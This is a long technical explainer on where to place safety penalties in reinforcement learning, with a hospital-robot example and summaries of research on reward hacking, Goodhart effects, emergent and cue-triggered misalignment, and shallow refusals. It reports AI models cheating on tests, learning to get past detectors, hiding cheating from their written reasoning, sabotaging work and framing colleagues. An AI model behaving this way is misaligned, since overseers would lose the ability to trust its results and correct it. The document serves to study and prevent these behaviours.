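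Adding a critic to a method that has none is a bigger decision, because for a language model it can mean training a second large network. The critic is most likely to help when episodes are long, harm follows from early decisions, and the cost signal arrives often enough to learn from. A critic is also necessary if the system must reject a dangerous action before taking it, since GRPO can compare attempts only after they have finished. For short responses that a cost model scores once at the end, sampling a group and normalising reward and cost separately takes less compute and is a reasonable first choice.

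A critic also needs examples of failure. If the training data contain almost none, it can predict a risk near zero everywhere and still look accurate. The designer should compare predicted and recorded failure rates on fresh episodes from the current policy, especially for actions that the policy has recently started to take more often. In training without a critic, the equivalent check is to measure, for each type of prompt, the share of groups in which every response is unsafe. A high share means that the penalty is hardly changing behaviour on those prompts, even if the average cost is falling.

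## Checking that behaviour changed, not only the penalised score

Training pushes the penalised score down, so the score usually falls whether or not the penalty has worked. The unwanted behaviour may have become rarer, but the policy may also have learned a form of it that the score misses. Alternatively, the scoring code may be broken, the penalty may have slowed all learning, or the gradient may be wrong, as it is with K1 in the loss. The score can look good in several of these cases, so the designer needs other runs to compare with and a measurement that training never used.

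### Comparison runs and an independent test

In this example, the robot has learned to keep its moisture sensor over the dry strip along the wall. A ceiling camera now films 200 trips by each of four policies, and someone counts the trips in which any wheel touched water. The figures in the table are invented.

| Policy | Wet trips, by sensor | Wet trips, by camera | Deliveries on time |
|---|---|---|---|
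| Before training | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Trained without the penalty | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Trained without the penalty, stopped early | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Trained with the penalty | 4% | 69% | 75% |

With the penalty, the sensor detected almost no wet trips, but the camera showed that they had fallen only from 95 to 69 per cent. An unpenalised run stopped at the same rate of on-time deliveries had 70 per cent. With 200 trips per run, a gap of less than about nine points could be chance, so the penalty had no detectable benefit over stopping training earlier.

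To make this comparison, the designer saves checkpoints of the unpenalised run and picks the one that matches the penalised policy's task performance. If both runs use the same algorithm, the designer can reasonably match on KL divergence from the reference policy instead. Either way, the table should include task performance, because a robot can avoid all wet trips by never leaving its dock.

The hospital must not use the camera's counts in the penalty or to choose β or the checkpoint. Otherwise it will tend to select policies whose wet trips the camera misses. If it needs the camera to choose between candidates, it should film new trips for the final test. Those trips will still resemble the training trips, so the hospital also needs to test behaviour in new situations separately.

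Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds, because even thousands of answers from one run don't show how much results vary between runs. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), a set of experiments on language models that could cheat at programming tasks, most runs either avoided cheating or ended up cheating 40 to 60 per cent of the time. If one run in five cheats this often, there is a 51 per cent chance that none of three runs will do so, and an 11 per cent chance that none of ten will.

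Zhou and Tao (2026) note in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that with three runs per method, if one method fails every time and the other never does, the p-value is still 0.1. With four runs per method, it is 0.03.

### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

The clearest case of a penalty that improved the training score but not the real one is the KL divergence penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed a "true" score that they could measure cheaply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this *gold* model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels, and then trained policies on the proxy scores alone.

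As training went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants (β here isn't a penalty weight). The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is at a divergence of 20, where the gold score is 1.79. At a divergence of 64 it is down to 1.35, and at about 148 the policy is no better than when it started.

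Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of different strengths to the reward. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one but the same gold scores. The penalty made the gold score settle sooner, an effect they liken to early stopping. A designer who compared only proxy scores at equal divergence would have concluded that the penalty produced better answers.

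A wrong gradient probably doesn't explain the result, because the penalty was in the reward, where the usual K1 estimate gives the correct gradient. But Gao and colleagues warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested only one policy size and one reward model size. PPO's clipping also limits each update, so adding a KL penalty may have less effect. The experiment is a good reason to include early stopping in the comparison, but it doesn't prove that KL penalties never help.

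Newer experiments with a gold and a proxy model show how misleading proxy scores can be for comparing remedies. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small language model with nine methods, using five seeds for each and no explicit KL penalty. The table shows seven of the methods, each at its highest gold score.

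| Method | Gold score | Proxy score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| InfoRM, a different way to train the reward model | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| DRO, which optimises for the worst plausible reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
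| DRRO, the paper's own method | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

InfoRM had the highest proxy score and the second-lowest gold score. All four established remedies in the table peaked below plain PPO, so a designer who could stop PPO at the right moment would have done better without them. In practice, nobody sees the gold score during training, so a remedy whose score declines slowly after its peak could still be the safer choice. Peak scores don't measure how fast that decline is.

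DRRO gives a bonus to high-scoring answers that the policy rarely produces, and it beat PPO and GRPO. But Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to help set the bonus size and tune the other settings. A designer without such a model might not get the same gain.

The amount of preference data also affects how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

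$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond roughly log M, more divergence brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. These experiments picked or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same improvement than picking the best of several answers, so the budget doesn't carry over directly to PPO.

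Penalties in the loss do not always work either. *Direct alignment* methods train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and these methods often favour long answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a length correction in the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

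*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a more encouraging result from adding a KL term to the loss for the prompt tokens only, not the response tokens. Across three tasks where standard training led to cheating rates of up to 100 per cent, this term kept them below 3 per cent, and accuracy by the true standard stayed the same or improved. Prompts come from a dataset, so their text doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. The gradient of a KL term computed from the full token distributions therefore isn't missing the part that accounts for sampling, unlike the gradient of one estimated from the policy's own responses.

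### When rare reward errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail to contain reward errors even when the divergence is almost zero. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. It matters how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as $1/t^2$ does. If the probability shrinks at least exponentially fast, as $e^{-t}$ does, the error is *light-tailed*.

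Suppose a policy produces errors larger than $t$ with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like its reference. Those errors add at least 10 to its average reward, however large $t$ is. The table shows the KL divergence needed to reach that probability.

| Error size $t$ | How often the policy produces it | KL divergence if the reference probability is $1/t^2$ | KL divergence if it is $e^{-t}$ |
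|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, gaining 10 units of reward always requires about 10 units of divergence, but with a heavy tail the required divergence shrinks as the errors get larger. In the last row, 99.99 per cent of responses are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed even though the average reward is much higher.

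Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any positive limit on divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality is light-tailed and errors make the reward heavy-tailed, quality approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence shrinks to zero.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result under stronger assumptions. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, and they say that real errors seem to violate it. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's content.

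The negative theorem shows that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which leaves room for quality to improve. Their measurements are mostly reassuring. Across tens of thousands of sampled token sequences, the scores from two open reward models looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous test on random text.

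They then searched directly for sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best of these in 1 per cent of its responses would gain less than 0.03 in average reward while adding 13.35 units of divergence, so this reward model was far from the dangerous case.

A single fault in a sensor or simulator, however, can produce an arbitrarily large number. If the robot earns a reward for distance travelled and its position estimate sometimes jumps by a kilometre, a KL penalty offers little protection. A bounded reward prevents the problem described by the theorem, but the designer has to cap the reward of each response or episode. If only the average is capped, the policy can still reach the cap through a few enormous errors. A cost that can fall far below zero needs a lower limit for the same reason.

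### Penalising where the policy goes

A KL penalty on actions has another weakness when one decision has lasting consequences. Suppose the robot passes the entrance to a loading bay at the start of a 1,000-step shift. Under its reference policy, the robot enters in one shift out of 1,000 and then stays until the shift ends. A faulty reward function rewards the robot for every step in the bay, and after training it enters in one shift out of ten.

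The two policies diverge by 0.37 at the entrance and agree everywhere else, so the average divergence over the shift is only 0.00037 per step. But the robot's share of time in the bay has risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and the divergence between the old and new distributions of time inside and outside the bay is 0.37. A penalty on actions would need a weight about 1,000 times as large to restrain the robot as much as a penalty on where it spends its time, and that weight would also block useful changes at every other junction.

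Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore recommend penalising changes in the policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Their theory starts from a reward that correlates with the true objective under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. But a policy trained on average speed learned to make self-driving cars block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call this *reward hacking* because the trained policy does worse on the true objective than the base policy, which is either the behaviour training started from or a sensible existing controller.

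They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward, which leads to the objective

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the policy's return under the flawed reward, σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy, $r$ is the correlation between the flawed and true rewards, and μ is the occupancy measure. Lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 doubles the recommended weight. A designer can estimate $r$ by scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour with an independent test.

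The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the ratio of the new visit frequency to the old one, averaged over the trained policy's visits, minus one. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy visits places that used to be rare. In the loading-bay example, the χ² divergence is 9.8 and the KL divergence is 0.37.

The table shows the true reward in four simulated environments, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Each figure is the median of five seeds at the best penalty weight, and higher is better.

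| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Simple grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
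| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. But for pandemic policy and glucose control, penalties on actions left the trained policy about where it started. In glucose control, slightly smaller insulin doses looked harmless individually, but over time they took patients far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty on occupancy recovered 86 per cent of the possible improvement in glucose control, but only 11 per cent for pandemic policy.

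Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by the true reward it produced, which a designer normally can't see. The occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of weights, which is probably the more useful advantage in practice.

The change also affects whether the penalty goes in the loss or the reward. A penalty on action probabilities can go in the loss, but no formula gives the occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's visits from the base policy's, and use its output to compute a penalty that they subtract from the reward. A penalty in the reward also affects earlier decisions, so some of the improvement may come from where the penalty is placed, not only from what it penalises.

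For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the whole response counts as one action, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They differ for a model that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad anywhere else. They train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the flawed one, and report better worst-case returns than the original method in all their environments. Their method also depends on an assumed correlation, so the trained policy still needs an independent test.

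### A detector that read the wrong position

Many safety penalties come from a detector that scores each response for signs of bad behaviour. Zhou and Tao trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems, showing it one test for each problem and hiding the others. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. An honest mistake can also fit this definition, but when people reviewed 126 such answers from an unpenalised run, 82 per cent had hard-coded the visible test.

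One group of runs used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In a trial on 256 saved answers, it scored a cheating answer above an honest one about 78 per cent of the time. Zhou and Tao then added the probe's score to the loss and subtracted it from the reward, each with a weight of 1.

The score stayed at about one billionth from the first recorded step to the end of training. In the final test, the three models cheated in 95 to 97 per cent of their answers, compared with 98 per cent for a model trained without any detector. In the trial, the probe had read the activations at the end of the code. During training, the software appended a fixed question and answer about honesty and read the activations after that text, where the probe gave nearly the same score to everything.

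Using both placements could not help. The reward penalty subtracted about a billionth from each reward. The loss term was just as weak, because the slope of the probe's logistic function at a score of $q$ is $q(1-q)$, also about a billionth. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a working probe would perform in either placement.

A short test before training would catch this fault. The designer runs labelled examples of good and bad behaviour through the exact code that training will use and checks that their scores differ. During training, the designer should log the spread of scores within each batch as well as the average. If the score is already at its minimum when training starts, a low score later isn't evidence that training reduced anything.

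Even a detector score that responds to behaviour may not reveal how much cheating remains. In another group of three runs, which used a different score and differed from each other only in the seed, the median penalised score was zero every time. The models cheated on 9, 13 and 93 per cent of their answers, a difference that only the hidden tests detected. Zhou and Tao also cite a finding by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) that penalising a model's visible reasoning can hide misconduct instead of removing it.

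### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A designer can discard a flagged answer instead of penalising it, so that it contributes nothing to the update. *Steering RL Training* compares the two options using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a programming task with a loophole that let the model replace the function meant to test its code. A correct answer earned 3 points, and any properly formatted answer earned another 0.5. Without intervention, the trained model cheated on about 79 per cent of the evaluation problems.

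The penalty was 3 points, so a flagged cheat scored 0.5, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and one flagged cheat. Their scores are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of −0.58, which makes it less likely. If the designer discards the cheat, the update doesn't push directly against it. When the group has no correct answer, all the scores are equal, so the penalty doesn't push against the cheat either.

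With a perfect detector, the cheating rate was about 0 per cent when cheats were penalised and 0.9 per cent when they were discarded. Discarding removed every successful cheat from training, but the model still tried to replace the test function more and more often, including in answers that were correct anyway. Across all the detectors tested, with the same number of runs for each method, cheating rose above 20 per cent in four runs with discarding and one with penalties.

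When the detector was unreliable, models trained with discarding had a solve rate 2.3 percentage points higher than models trained with penalties at the same detector accuracy. Discarding a wrongly flagged answer only wastes that answer, whereas penalising it trains the model to avoid something harmless. A designer with an accurate detector should therefore probably choose the penalty, and one whose detector raises many false alarms has a reason to test both.

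The size of the penalty also matters. In one failed run, the detector was right 90 per cent of the time, so the average reward for cheating was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. The reward for a wrong answer was only 0.5, so the model still got more reward on average by cheating on problems it couldn't solve.

A general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let $G$ be the extra reward for a correct answer, $s$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, $q$ the share of cheats that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. Cheating earns less than trying honestly if the penalty $P$ satisfies

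$$P > \frac{(1-s)\,G}{q-f}$$

With $G$ = 3, $q$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.1, a penalty of 3 is enough only if the model solves the problem more than 20 per cent of the time. For a problem it never solves, the penalty must exceed 3.75. That minimum doubles to 7.5 if the detector catches only 70 per cent of cheats ($q$ = 0.7) and flags 30 per cent of honest answers ($f$ = 0.3). If the detector flags cheats and honest answers at the same rate, no penalty is enough.

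In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended these experiments to ten seeds per method and twice as many training steps. They found that including easier problems reduced cheating, as the rule predicts. They also counted a run as a failure if its rate of correct answers fell below half the starting model's, so that a broken model wouldn't be counted as safe.

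The rule assumes that the detector stays equally accurate during training, which was often not the case. With a simple penalty from a probe or a language model judge, most runs still ended in cheating. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were right only 70 or 90 per cent of the time did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. A policy can learn which kinds of answer a real detector misjudges, but random errors have no pattern for it to exploit. Larger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating more strongly but also increased the incentive to exploit a real detector's mistakes.

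These results look worse than the earlier ones, in which none of the three runs with a probe penalty learned to cheat. The difference may be due more to the probes' training data than to the number of seeds, because the earlier probe was trained on the same programming task and the later one on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from their own runs, it suppressed cheating again, although its scores became less reliable with new seeds.

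A detector's accuracy before training was thus a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty. The designer should regularly label a fresh sample of answers during training, including answers the detector didn't flag, and use it to measure the detector's accuracy again. If the share of missed cases rises while the average penalty falls, the policy is learning to get past the detector.

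## Testing whether the behaviour survives outside the training conditions

Whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward, it is computed only on situations that occur in training. Many policies can have the same low penalty in those situations and still behave differently elsewhere. Stating a limit doesn't remove the problem because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data.

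### Robots with the same training penalty

Suppose the hospital's cleaners always put a yellow sign next to a wet floor. The robot's camera reports the shine of the water as $x_1$ and the sign as $x_2$, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The robot enters a corridor with probability

$$\sigma(2 - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)$$

where σ is the logistic function and training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The sign and the water always appear together in training, so only the sum of the two weights affects the robot's behaviour there.

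| Corridor | Relies on the shine ($w$ = 6, 0) | Relies on the sign ($w$ = 0, 6) | Relies on both ($w$ = 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no sign (in training) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wet, with sign (in training) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wet, no sign (new) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Dry, with sign (new) | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

All three robots have the same return, cost and KL divergence in training, so no choice of β, λ or d can distinguish them. If both weights start at zero, training produces the last column, because every update changes them equally. If the sign is more conspicuous, with an input of 3 instead of 1, the sign accounts for nine tenths of the total, and the robot enters an unmarked wet corridor 80 per cent of the time. Adding some training trips with unmarked wet floors would help, but moving the penalty would not, because every placement changes the weights through the same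 probability.

Language models show the same ambiguity. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand.

### A KL term that worked while it was on

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained neither. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

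Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. One defence added to the loss 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the same harmful examples. Another, LDIFS, added a penalty for changes in the model's internal activations. A third left the loss unchanged and mixed in 5 per cent safe examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them especially low probability.

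The first two columns below are averages over the four datasets. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to learn arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Correct answers in swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| KL divergence in the loss | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
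| LDIFS in the loss | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% |

Training computed the KL term only on narrow examples, but its effect carried over to general questions, where it cut misaligned answers by more than 90 per cent. It also stopped the model from learning the swapped arithmetic, though it did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. LDIFS achieved almost nothing, so what a loss term measures can matter more than its being in the loss. Each figure in the last column comes from a single run, as does each result behind the averages, and the experiment did not test the same penalty in a reward.

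Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, in which the KL term suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the term. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment requires a smaller change in a model's parameters than misalignment in only one subject, and is also more stable.

Changing the pace of training does not seem to be a substitute for a safety penalty. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and one dataset, and none improved behaviour in other subjects while keeping the training loss similar or lower.

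### Misalignment that needs a cue

A policy can also pass the usual tests and misbehave only when something in the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when insecure code made up only 20 per cent of the mixture.

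The Python format is a cue, like the yellow sign. In another experiment, the cue was the subject of fish. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Later training on good behaviour reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After training on 10,000 examples of harmless chat, a model first trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of questions in the Python format, about ten times its rate without that format. This low rate shows that the extra training mostly worked, but a standard test without the Python format would have missed the remaining misalignment.

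Dubiński and colleagues also studied *inoculation prompting*, in which every harmful training example includes an instruction that makes the harmful behaviour seem acceptable. This is meant to give the model less reason to change how it behaves without the instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. When they repeated the instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6 per cent of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. PPO and GRPO also train on the policy's own samples, so the lower figure may be the better guide to reinforcement learning. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding examples in which the model describes itself reduced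 this cue-dependent misalignment.

These experiments varied the training data and the prompts, not whether the penalty was in the loss or the reward. They show that narrow training can leave misbehaviour in situations nobody has tested.

### Cheating for reward

In the best-known case in reinforcement learning, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in 2025 on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged other work and cooperated with malicious users. Dubiński and colleagues add that after later RLHF, the model's misalignment depended on the context.

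Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. In one version, they told the models about three cheats, asked the models not to use them, and trained with KL weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Every model learned to cheat under most of these weights. For Olmo 7B, average misalignment over six tests was 4.0 per cent without a KL penalty and 4.3 per cent at the highest weight, so a penalty of this size gave no visible protection.

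A higher KL weight made Olmo 32B more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that this may be why the misalignment spread less, since cheating without mentioning it may be closer to memorisation. For a designer who monitors the reasoning, the reduced spread would not be worth making the cheating harder to detect.

In another version, the models learned about the cheats from documents and were trained without a KL penalty. One Olmo 7B run gave misaligned answers to 2.5 per cent of general questions but misbehaved in 65 per cent of the trials that tested whether it would frame a colleague. A second run with a different seed misbehaved in 39 per cent of those trials. A designer who used only the general questions would have thought both models fairly safe.

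Yudelson and Ivanov found much less spread from cheating to broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks with no KL penalty and no documents about cheating. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated more than before on new tasks, especially other coding tasks. But they scored close to zero on the misalignment tests from the Anthropic study. The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on harmful examples.

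The missing KL penalty was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, possibly because no single trick worked everywhere. The absence of documents about cheating is another plausible reason. The studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, and none of them compares a penalty in the loss with one in the reward.

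### Refusals that stop after a few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of a response. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version with no safety training answered 68.6 per cent of such requests harmfully, but this fell to 2.1 per cent when the researchers made this version start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

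A policy can avoid nearly all of the penalty by learning to open with a polite refusal. Suppose it starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and finishes 90% of the answers it starts. Its average penalty is then 0.0009 times the penalty weight. Learning to stop halfway through would lower that average very little, and the policy could learn this only from the one response in 1,000 that starts harmfully. This holds whether the penalty is in the reward or in a loss term computed on the policy's own samples.

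Safety training often fails when someone other than the model writes the start of its answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. With forty tokens, it did so 57.0 per cent of the time. Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. The two rates fell to 2.8 and 4.5 per cent.

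A loss term has the practical advantage that a designer can compute it on any text, including text that the policy would almost never write. To get the same coverage from a reward penalty, the designer has to start some training responses from a harmful opening.

A more recent measurement suggests that ordinary methods still have this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 with a staged training order and 3.3 with standard DPO (direct preference optimisation), a direct alignment method.

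The shallow change is also easy to undo. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Qi and colleagues responded with a new fine-tuning loss that restrains the early tokens most. It multiplies the usual gradient at token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

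where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The factor is 1 at the start. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 if $\beta_t$ = 2, the setting for tokens two to five, and 0.89 if $\beta_t$ = 0.1, the setting after token five. The early tokens therefore stop changing while the later ones can still adapt.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama 2 | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, restrained loss |
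|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmful answers behind a trigger phrase, tested with it | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The last row is worrying because the fine-tuning data were harmless. The restrained loss kept most of the benefit of harmless fine-tuning, though accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7. These results compare training with and without the loss term, so they don't show that a safety penalty works better in the loss than in the reward. The protection also depends on who runs the fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can insist on this loss, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

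### When the reference policy is only guessing

A KL penalty might fail in unfamiliar situations even if it still applied, because the reference policy has no relevant experience either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) develop this argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* for a reference policy that has learned to predict a trusted person's actions.

Keeping a robot close to an imitation of a safe person does not guarantee that it stays close to the person. For example, if a human driver would never enter the loading bay, a model trained on the driver's trips might still give entering a probability of one in 1,000 per shift, because the trips can't rule it out. A robot that enters in one shift out of 1,000 would then have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the driver.

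The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program for generating the driver's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that fits the driver's past behaviour.
2. Alter it so that after some event that has never yet happened, it switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The alteration needs some extra code, say Δ bits, to describe the event, the reward, a target value and a search for a good policy.
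4. The event has never happened, so both programs fit the past equally well. The altered one keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
5. Once the event happens, a trained policy can follow the high-reward behaviour at a total KL cost of about Δ bits.

If the extra code takes 20 bits, it adds about 13.9 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when using natural logarithms), no matter how long the policy then continues. More data about the driver helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

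Cohen and colleagues tried a version of this with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. It played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited the total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral. Switching to silence used much of the limit at the start, but staying silent added little further divergence. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations 88.7 per cent of the time.

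In longer conversations with the same total allowance, silence was as common or more common, although the divergence per token was lower. As with the robot that stayed in the loading bay, a low average per step can hide a lasting change of behaviour. This can also happen with a fixed weight β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that such training moves the policy towards the optimum given earlier, which weights the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference produces a silent conversation with probability $e^{-10}$, silence becomes the dominant behaviour once its extra reward exceeds 10β, which is 0.5 at β = 0.05.

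How far the argument applies to real systems depends on its premises, which have uneven support:

- **The reference leaves room for behaviour that people would not show.** The experiment supports this. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. They did not count any.
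- **Policies with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe.** The experiment doesn't test this, as the researchers say. Silence is simple for reasons that have nothing to do with being optimal.
- **Training finds these policies.** It found silence in most runs. One of the four runs with 10 nats learned to get much less reward, and the researchers left it out as insufficiently trained.
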